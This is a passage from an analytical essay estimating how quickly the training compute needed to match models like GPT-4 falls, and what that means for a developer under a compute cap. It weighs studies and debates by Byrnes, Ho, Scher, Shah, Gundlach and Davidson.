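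The first part is the core learning algorithm. Byrnes credits the transformer with a very large gain, and everything since 2018 with probably less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. (Ho and colleagues put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6×, nearly a quarter of all the progress they measured on a logarithmic scale.) The second part is techniques that let models handle long inputs, which Byrnes considers important but cannot quantify. The third is optimisation for particular hardware, such as faster code and lower-precision arithmetic. This might give 20× over a careless first attempt, but the gain is limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. The fourth is better data, including text written by paid experts and the outputs of stronger models. The last is changes that are hard to express as efficiency gains, such as training models to reason at length,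 process images and use tools.

On this account, the eight-month figure is largely an artefact. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, merely training larger transformers will register as new algorithmic progress. One commenter on the essay doubted this because the dataset contains models of many sizes from many dates after 2018, so the fit should have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy because time and compute are so strongly correlated in the data.

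Another commenter disputed the estimate of 20× for optimisation, citing the share of the hardware's theoretical speed that large training runs achieve. It was 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019 (on a single chip), 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure on the list was 55%, less than twice the lowest. The commenter argued that most optimisation work only offsets the growing overhead of moving data around larger clusters. Byrnes accepted the point about flat utilisation, and in the revised essay treats 20× as the gain over a poor starting point on unchanged hardware.

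This dispute matters less than it seems to if the cap is on operations. Ho and colleagues calculated compute from model size and data, so their estimate excludes gains from code that runs the same operations faster. Such code also wouldn't help a developer under this kind of cap, though it would help one with a fixed number of chips.

Byrnes's test case shows how much the distinction can change a rate. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. That is a 600-fold drop in cost, or a halving about every nine months. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, learning algorithms 5×, optimisation 2.5× and better data 8×. Only algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they would reduce it 40×, or by half every 16 months, which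 is near the slow end of the direct comparisons.

The large factor for data also shows a weakness of perplexity as a measure. Better data should help more on reasoning tasks than on predicting Wikipedia articles, so Byrnes thinks the 2024 study captures little of its benefit. The study can still capture some of it. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. By their estimate, a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this one change in the data was equivalent to almost four years of progress. Their formula can't distinguish such a change from a better algorithm. They do show that such changes are unlikely to explain their result, since about 85% of their models had trained on the benchmark's own training text, and fitting only those models gave a halving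 time of 5.7 months.

### Why catch-up may be faster today

The study covers only pretraining and leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards, which Epoch AI calls another key driver of improvement in its summary of the work. The excluded methods include simple step-by-step prompting, the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, and the training that lets a model carry out long tasks as an agent using software tools. Most of these methods became important after 2023, when the study's data end. Much of their effect would not show up in perplexity anyway, as the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 illustrate.

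Ho and colleagues also excluded models that had learned from a stronger model, because they expected distillation to follow different scaling behaviour. That was reasonable for a study of pretraining algorithms, but it means their estimate leaves out a follower's main advantage. Later estimates of the rate of progress, based on models that match GPT-4 and its successors, are much higher.

These omissions bias the estimate downward, while selection and scale may bias it upward, and nobody has measured all of these effects on the same set of models. An estimate of 3× a year may well be too high for a developer that can neither distil the paused models nor improve its post-training. A developer that can do both will probably progress faster than 3× a year, at least on tasks that post-training improves.

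## Matching GPT-4 and later models with less training compute

GPT-4 is a good test of catch-up progress because 186 of the 248 models that Epoch AI tracks now rank above it. It was the strongest model in the world when OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI did not disclose its training compute, according to *OpenAI*, Stanford CRFM's assessment of the company's transparency. Epoch AI estimates it at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision.

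Comparisons between finished models include the effects of distillation and post-training, which the 2024 perplexity study does not. They also count some score gains that aren't progress, such as those from training a model specifically for the tests.

### Which models caught up, and with how much compute

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Comparison with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | |
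| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.67 against 1.60 on the Rosetta Stone paper's scale |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Same ECI score, 122 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | April 2025 | 7.8 × 10^23 | Better than Qwen2.5-72B, the successor to Qwen2-72B |
| EXAONE 4.0 1.2B | July 2025 | roughly 1.4 × 10^23 | At least 25 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 21.5 |

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Opus is weak evidence that matching GPT-4 took less training compute, because Epoch AI estimated Opus's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

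Alibaba's Qwen2-72B is a much better comparison. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* lists it as tied with GPT-4, and it used a seventh of GPT-4's training compute. Other developers got similar results that year. Erdil (2024) reported in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did better overall than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI puts the training compute for a Llama 3 model of that size at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's.

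Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each fragment of text, and only those count towards training compute. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, from the South Korean company LG, has 1.2 billion parameters. Its figure in the table, 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, is the July 2025 value of a trend line that starts at GPT-4 and runs through successive record lows, rather than a direct estimate. That much compute would train a model of this size on about 19 trillion fragments of text. Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, so the order of magnitude is plausible.

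Such a small model probably doesn't really equal GPT-4, because small models tend to know fewer facts, which a composite score can hide. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, with a composite score of 42 each. But on a separate test of factual knowledge and avoiding invented answers, Qwen scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10.

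OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gives a safer upper bound on the compute needed to match GPT-4. The open-weight model, released in August 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. It scores about 24 on the 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' index, more than the original release of Qwen3 235B, a far larger model from the same year. GPT-4-level performance therefore needed at least 70 times less compute after two and a half years, and perhaps 150 times less.

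The record for 2026 is harder to establish. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists the sizes and scores of many newer models but not their training compute. Some of these models may have used less compute than the 2025 figures, but size and score aren't enough to tell, because a small model trained on a very large amount of text can still use a lot of compute.

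### From two models to a yearly rate

Two models with the same score give a rate directly:

yearly gain = (C_old ÷ C_new)^(12 ÷ months between releases)

Qwen2-72B needed a seventh of GPT-4's training compute and came out just under 15 months later. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 7^(12 ÷ 14.8), or 4.8×, per year. If OpenAI used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the rate falls to 2.8× per year, and if it used twice as much, the rate rises to 8.5×.

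The calculation underestimates progress when the later model is also better. About 25 months after GPT-4, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 27 times less training compute, which again works out at 4.7× a year. But this leaves out the part of Alibaba's progress that went into exceeding GPT-4. If Qwen3-30B-A3B were 0.3 units better on the Rosetta Stone scale, it would fall between GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By that paper's estimate of the return on compute, a 0.3-unit improvement is equivalent to using about 6 times more compute. The total gain would then be 160-fold, or 11× a year, more than double the 4.7× estimate.

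Starting from an inefficient model causes the opposite error, making algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 after a training run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The 13-fold difference in compute does not mean that algorithms improved 13-fold in a week. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, over a year.

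### Scher's lines through record lows

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, used many models at once to reduce these problems. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on Artificial Analysis' index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time.

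Scher set a threshold at every fifth point on the index. For each threshold, Scher took the first model in the data to reach it, then added only the later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models, on a graph of the logarithm of compute against release date, gives the yearly rate.

| Score of at least | Record-setters | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the mean |
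|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 8.6× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb to Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |

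Scher also calculated rates of 2× to 11× for thresholds from 50 to 60. Each rate comes from a line based on two models released within two months of each other, so Scher excluded these rates from the mean.

Scher's headline results are a weighted mean and a median of the slopes. The weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The median, which includes the thresholds above 45, is 16× a year. At these rates, the training compute required halves every 2 months and every 2.9 months respectively, compared with every eight months in the 2024 perplexity study.

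The median is the better summary because a single threshold raises the mean so much. Removing the 45-point line, which covers less than seven months and begins with Grok 3, lowers the weighted mean from 57× to 25×. Removing the 25-point line as well lowers it to 17×. The weights were a matter of judgement, though changing those for the lowest thresholds makes little difference.

GPT-4 scored 21.5, so the nearest threshold is 20, where the rate was 8.6× a year. The line for 20 points has the most record-setting models and covers one of the longest periods. The lines for 5, 10 and 15 points also begin with GPT-4, because the data include no weaker models from before 2023 with known compute. Their starting points are too high, because GPT-4 used the compute to score far above those thresholds. A capped developer would close a 100× gap in 2.1 years at 8.6× a year, or in 1.1 years at 57×.

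Scher also checked the 60× figure against two Alibaba models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months later, outperformed it with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times less. At 57× a year, an 11-fold reduction should take 7.1 months, so the pair fits the trend. However, Scher chose both models partly because they were near the frontier of compute efficiency, and a single pair can't show what is typical. The two base models, before post-training, were also very close in ability, so most of the saving in this case must have come from pretraining, including whatever text Alibaba's larger models generated for it.

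Errors in the compute estimates are also a problem, because a method that looks for record lows will pick out models whose compute has been underestimated. In an early version of the analysis, mistaken database entries for a few models produced a rate of about 200× a year. Scher corrected the errors that affected the lines most, but ordinary noise remains, and a larger set of models is more likely to include one whose estimate is far too low.

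Scher's overall estimate of catch-up progress, based on all this and the earlier literature, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. It covers the previous couple of years and the year ahead.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, thought that most of the result came from two inefficient models. In Shah's view, xAI with Grok 3 and Meta with Llama 3.1 405B had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later developers could match these models with less compute and without much new progress. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

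Shah also argued that the slopes varied too much for the method to be reliable. The slopes ranged from 1.2× to 19,400× a year even when Scher used only the most trustworthy compute estimates. When Scher also included models with uncertain compute, such as Grok 4, one slope exceeded 10^16× a year.

Scher answered the first objection by removing both models and rerunning the analysis. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Even without Grok 3, the line for 45 points fell by 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. Shah accepted that the claim about the two models was wrong, but pointed out that the drop in the mean was large for such a small change in the data.

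Scher's own tables still support Shah's proposal to separate the two cases. When Scher kept only confident compute estimates, which excluded GPT-4, the line for the 20-point threshold began in July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1, and the rate rose from 8.6× to 40× a year. Progress may also have been faster in the later period, so the starting model may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is still a reason to expect slower catch-up if the companies that pause have efficient models.

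The lines for 30 to 40 points suggest that inefficient leading models explain only part of the fast rates. These lines apparently begin with V3 and R1, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that took little compute for their ability, yet they still give rates of 16× to 26× a year. Shah considered these rates reasonable, if slightly high, as a measure of how fast the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls. But Shah thought they overstated catch-up progress, because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and more of the later models are reasoning models.

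Scher accepted the first two points as important limitations. The third depends on whether one counts the compute used to run a model as well as to train it. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps, so it can reach a given score with less training but more computation each time it is used. In Scher's comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B took one-eleventh as much compute to train as the older Qwen2.5-72B, but running the index with it cost about 11 times as much (about $38, compared with $3.40).

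Estimates based on running costs are therefore lower. Tadepalli uses a figure equivalent to a 3.2× yearly fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The figure comes from the prices of open-weight models, after removing the effect of better hardware. Scher argued that running costs rarely matter for catastrophic risk, citing a paper in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah replied that these costs matter for the hardest tasks that are currently worth automating.

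Scher's way of counting is mostly right under a cap on training runs, because the cap doesn't limit how much compute a developer uses to run the finished model. It would be wrong under a limit on total computing capacity. The objection about training for benchmarks applies in both cases, because a developer can match the frontier's test scores without matching its capabilities.

By the end of the exchange, Scher and Shah disagreed less than the headline figures suggested. Both thought 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. Scher now estimated roughly 10× to 30× a year, without claiming that the method could give a precise number. Shah expected somewhat less.

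### Estimates on Epoch AI's scale

Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same method in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They grouped models into overlapping capability bands, each 0.3 units wide, and fitted a line through the record lows in each band that had enough of them. The ten bands gave rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×.

A band has an upper limit as well as a lower one, which partly solves the problem of later models being much better than the first. It also leaves fewer models to compare, and the results are just as unstable as Scher's. GPT-4, at 1.60, falls in the band from 1.4 to 1.7, where the training compute needed fell 10× a year. The largely overlapping band from 1.3 to 1.6 gave 300×. Ho and colleagues therefore considered the method quite unreliable and used it only to check their main estimate of 6×.

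Scher disagreed with that ranking. The main estimate depends on a return on compute that Ho and colleagues worked out from only 12 models. Scher also objected that they left out distilled models.

However, when Ho and colleagues included distilled models, their main estimate changed only from 6× to 5×. That estimate tracks models that set new records for capability, and most distilled models are smaller versions of stronger ones, so distillation could still help a follower. When the team instead tracked the models with the best methods for their date, whatever their capability, the main analysis gave 9× a year, with a range from 3× to 40×. This approach is more relevant to a capped developer, and its result is close to the 8.6× that Scher found at GPT-4's level.

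Anson Ho returned to the subject in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, prompted partly by Scher. Ho's best guess, which accounts for post-training compute, is 10× a year (80% interval 2× to 50×). Ho is sceptical of fitting lines to a handful of record-setters, but is somewhat reassured that quite different methods all give gains of several times a year.

One of these methods compares models at equal compute. The essay measures how far gpt-oss-20b outscored GPT-3 on MMLU, then uses other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. This gives 2× to 5× a year over five years. MMLU's ceiling may hide some of gpt-oss-20b's advantage, but 60× a year is hard to reconcile with this result.

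Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain even a 10× gain per year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs have much in common. Ho thinks much of the measured gain comes from better data, including text written by other models, and some comes from larger training runs.

In the estimates that cover the longest periods, the training compute needed to match an efficient leader such as GPT-4 falls by about 5× to 10× a year. Estimates of 16× or more come mostly from periods of a year or less, and may reflect either a real acceleration or the one-off shift to reasoning models.

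### The forecasts for September 2026

As a possible test of their views, Scher and Shah also each forecast the least training compute with which any model would reach an index score of 65 by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 in Scher's data and took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval | Fall in one year |
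|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 12.7× |

The forecasts can't be settled as written because the index has changed. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests that the best models had nearly mastered, and top scores dropped to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index further towards tasks in which models act as agents. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, only two of which are updated forms of tests from 2025. According to Globaia, the company re-scored only the newest models for this version.

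DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's scores show how far the scale has moved. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* lists 32.9, apparently on the early 2026 version, and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists 25.4, apparently after a later revision. Both sites list the same results for the model on the individual tests.

Those results also cast doubt on the original target of 65. The index was a simple average of ten tests when Scher used it, but the ten scores LLMBase lists for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp average 57.1, not 65.9. The 65.9 figure may belong to a later DeepSeek model, in which case reaching 65 was harder than matching DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

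The fairest substitute is to look for models trained with less compute that beat DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index. By April 2026, Qwen3.5 35B A3B had scored 37 points to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's 32.9. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, like Qwen3-30B-A3B. If Alibaba trained it on about as much text as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

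That would put the result within both 80% intervals but above both central forecasts. This model would have met Shah's figure of 3 × 10^23 only if Alibaba had trained it on about 17 trillion tokens or fewer, and Scher's figure only with 11 trillion or fewer. Both amounts are less than the 18 trillion tokens Alibaba had already used for Qwen2.5 in 2024.

A harder target of 65 points might make little difference. Alibaba's next model of the same design, Qwen3.6 35B A3B, ranks above Google's Gemma 4 31B on Artificial Analysis' newer Progress Index, and Gemma scored 39 on the early 2026 version of the older index. Alibaba was already on Qwen 3.8 by August, so Qwen3.6 presumably came out before the deadline.

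The most impressive small models of 2026 are less relevant here than their size suggests, because training them can still take a lot of compute. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this model scored within a point of two others with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. But it uses all 27 billion of its parameters for each token, so it needs about nine times as much compute per token as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3 billion. Training it on the same text as Qwen3-30B-A3B would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took.

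On these assumptions, the known compute requirement fell about fivefold between September 2025 and September 2026. The rate could have been higher, since Qwen3.5 achieved that reduction in little more than half a year and a model trained with even less compute may have followed. A fivefold annual fall is slower than either forecaster expected, but close to the 4.8× annual fall between GPT-4 and Qwen2-72B.

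## Experiments on whether efficiency gains depend on scale

The catch-up formula assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested this by training old and new language model designs at a range of sizes. They concluded that most of the efficiency gained over the past decade came from scale-dependent improvements, meaning methods whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the size of the run. For the methods behind this progress, the gain mostly grows as runs get larger.

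The old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. It reads text one fragment at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. In a transformer, each fragment can draw directly on all the earlier ones in the passage instead of relying on a fixed-size memory, and chips can process a whole passage in parallel.

### Training both designs at several sizes

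The team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million, all on a public collection of web text. The transformer runs used between about 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. Training GPT-4 took about 20 million times as much compute as the largest of these runs.

The team plotted the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute, then compared how much compute the two designs needed to reach the same loss. A transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much. The transformer reached a loss of 4.4 with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 26 times as much. Between these two points, every tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

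Most other improvements helped about equally at every scale. The team built a "retro" transformer by undoing four changes that developers have made since 2017, including newer ways of encoding word order and of rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. The retro and modern versions improved with compute at almost the same rate, and the retro one needed only about 1.3 times as much compute to match the modern one. Replacing Adam, the standard rule for updating a model's parameters, with an older rule also made about the same difference at every size.

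Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that this combined gain of 1.3× is smaller than the 3.5× obtained by multiplying the gains from the separate changes. Presumably, several of the changes partly solve the same problem. In a revised version of the paper, the full set of changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a gain of 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×. Estimates of algorithmic progress that multiply published gains will therefore tend to be too high.

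Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives examples of improvements that help at small scale and improvements that help mainly at large scale. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common today. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs, does little for small models but much more for large ones.

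### Two changes account for most of the gain

The second scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into the model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times more compute would train a model about 29 times larger on only 3.5 times more text. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that the two should grow equally, by about 10 times each.

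Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of this change by calculation rather than experiment. They took the Chinchilla formula as correct and worked out how much compute the older rule wastes. They calculated almost no waste at 10^19 FLOP, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and more than 9 at 2 × 10^23. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older rule until 2022, which the team says is unclear for many models.

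To estimate the total gain, the team extended the measured curves to the size of notable models in each year. It then added the rebalancing, the small changes and a flat 2× for a newer design called mixture-of-experts. The totals in circulation differ because they refer to different years and to different versions of the paper:

| Version | Year and compute | Move to transformers | Rebalancing | Everything else | Total |
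|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2025, 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 846× | nearly 10× | about 2.6× | 21,400× |
| November 2025 | 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× |
| Revised | 2023, about the same compute | 352× | 3.7× | about 2.6× | 3,360× |

The first two rows describe the same inventions at different scales. Models in 2025 used about 15 times as much compute as those in 2023, and this alone roughly tripled the estimated gain. The third row differs from the second because the gap between the two designs widened slightly less in the revised version's measurements, from 7.9× to 29× at the same two losses. The ICML 2026 abstract still gives 6,930×.

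The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 to 91% of the total efficiency gain in every row, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 6,930× gain averages 2.23× a year over 2012 to 2023. This is somewhat below the 2.8× a year in the 2024 study of 231 models, a rate that halves the compute needed every eight months.

### How a low compute budget lengthens the wait

James Tillman, the author of Forethought's notes, used these results to ask how fast efficiency would have grown if nobody had been able to train larger models. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 shrinks to 155-fold. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. (The paper's own discussion gives only 20× at 10^18 FLOP, but that can't be right if the transformer was already 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.)

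| What counts as progress, 2017 to 2025 | Doubling time | Time to close a 100× gap |
|---|---|---|
| All gains, measured at the 2025 frontier | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| All gains, measured at 10^18 FLOP | 13 months | 7.2 years |
| Gains other than transformers and rebalancing | 5.8 years | 39 years |

The last row spreads the 2.6× gain from the small changes and mixture-of-experts over the same eight years. It is far too pessimistic as a forecast, because it leaves out better data and all post-training. But it shows how heavily the 13-month figure depends on the transformer, which a capped developer already uses and so can't gain from again.

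The doubling time also depends on the starting date. Tillman's calculation begins in 2017, when the transformer appeared. The paper treats the LSTM as a design available in 2012, and spreading the 155-fold gain over the 13 years from 2012 to 2025 gives a doubling time of 21 months. At that rate, a 100× gap would take almost 12 years to close.

The 13-month figure is specific to a budget of 10^18 FLOP and doesn't apply to every fixed budget. The gain is smaller there because the budget is very small, not because it is constant. A developer limited to 2 × 10^23 FLOP throughout, who used LSTMs in 2017 and modern transformers in 2025, would have gained the full 21,400-fold. Tillman notes that each level of compute has its own doubling time. The relevant number for a compute cap is therefore the gain from new methods at the size of the cap, and any cap that governments are likely to choose would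 be far above 10^18 FLOP.

A cap removes one source of measured progress, the growing benefit of methods developers already use as models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, each larger than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers does not grow when the newer design is counted as a flat 2× gain. The comparison with transformers is the relevant one for a follower, which needs to improve on the methods behind the paused models, and those models are transformers too.

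This weakens the eight-month estimate more than it weakens the direct comparisons between GPT-4 and later models. The 2024 study covered years of rapid growth in compute, which may have inflated its result. Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4 with less compute, so growth in compute cannot have inflated that saving. A capped developer's saving would also appear in the smaller of the two runs.

### Extrapolating from very small models

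The experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP and the largest total is for 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the team extrapolated its curves by about five orders of magnitude, and by more than six for the LSTM, whose runs were smaller. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this extrapolation heroic and adds that scale dependence might itself vary with scale. The result is also sensitive to modest changes in the measurements. In the revised version of the paper, the measured advantage rose from 6.3× to 7.9× at the higher loss and from 26× to 29× at the lower loss, which halved the total for 2023.

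The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while the team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. Settings can matter a lot. When the team turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. That drop is two-thirds of the difference between the two loss levels at which the team compared the designs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could narrow the measured gap or even change how it grows.

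I would still trust the direction of the result, because the advantage quadrupled within the range the team tested and earlier researchers had found that transformers also scale better than LSTMs in modelling speech. I have much less confidence in the specific totals.

### Better data and post-training

The team did not experiment with training data and left gains from better data out of its totals because published estimates were too uncertain. This is a large omission. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different text collections are hard to compare. At 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved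 it 3.7-fold.

The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable here. Together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year, which would close a 100× gap in 7.3 years. Tillman's estimate is almost the same, at 7.2 years, but the gain behind it came mainly from the switch to transformers. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Their result is the better guide for a capped developer because it shows that efficiency at a small fixed budget kept improving well after that switch.

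Data improvements may depend on scale in the opposite direction, helping small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any useful text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run has to repeat it many times, which hurts performance. Tillman cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. If so, better filtering helps developers under a low cap more than it helps the frontier, though the 12-fold gain would shrink under a higher cap.

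It is harder to tell whether efficiency gains from post-training depend on scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models, can reward a model only for solving problems it already sometimes solves. Tillman notes that small models plateau much lower than large ones under this kind of training, and thinks it likely that the method depends on scale, but calls the question deeply uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues measured compute-equivalent gains at different sizes for pretraining, but nobody has done so for this method.

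Recent history also limits how much scale can explain. In its February 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. Similarly, Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a quarter of Grok 3's training compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The flat 2× estimate for mixture-of-experts models is probably too low. In these models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, parts of the network consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each fragment of text. The model can therefore have many more parameters than a conventional "dense" model without performing more operations.

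Tillman cites two later estimates of the advantage over dense models, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the advantage grows with compute. The estimates disagree considerably, since the higher one is for runs a hundred times smaller, but both contradict a constant 2× advantage.

A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about the MIT paper, explained why many studies underestimate sparse models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. In experiments from January 2025 that the commenter cited, a model that used one in eight of its parameters at a time was 3 times as efficient as a dense one, and a model that used one in 32 was 6 times as efficient. To get the full benefit, these models needed 3 and 6 times as much text per active parameter as the dense one, so a study that trains both designs on the amount of text that suits the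 dense one will miss part of the gain.

Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the paper's original total for 2023 from 6,930× to about 24,000×, slightly above the 22,000× in the 2024 study. This match is weak evidence, because every factor is uncertain and many models in 2023 were still dense. But with the 7× factor, scale-dependent improvements may account for an even larger share of past progress than in the paper's estimate. Mixture-of-experts models are now common, so capped developers already have most of this gain, and it would stop growing once their runs reached the cap.

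### Measuring progress one year at a time

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks scale dependence has only a small effect on the estimates that matter most. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he considers whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate their own progress without more hardware. This scenario resembles a compute cap because training compute stays roughly constant while methods improve.

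Davidson agrees that estimates of algorithmic progress are too high if they credit a method with benefits that came from later growth in compute. But AI companies probably measure progress over months, not decades, and their training runs grow only modestly in that time. In Davidson's example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The company would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model using 2025 methods. It divides 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 and reports a gain of about 3× in a year.

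To find the gain at constant compute, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5×. A 100× gap closes in 3.8 years at 3.3× a year (the unrounded result of the first calculation) and in 5 years at 2.5× a year.

Davidson warns that all of these numbers are made up. The correction could be larger. If every new method's advantage grew with scale as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, tripling the compute would multiply the measured gain by about 1.6. The 3.3× a year would then fall to 2.1×, and a 100× gap would take 6.2 years to close. That is close to a worst case, since most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested showed no scale dependence. Davidson's argument also doesn't resolve the scale-dependence problem for estimates that span a decade, including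 the one behind the usual 3× a year.

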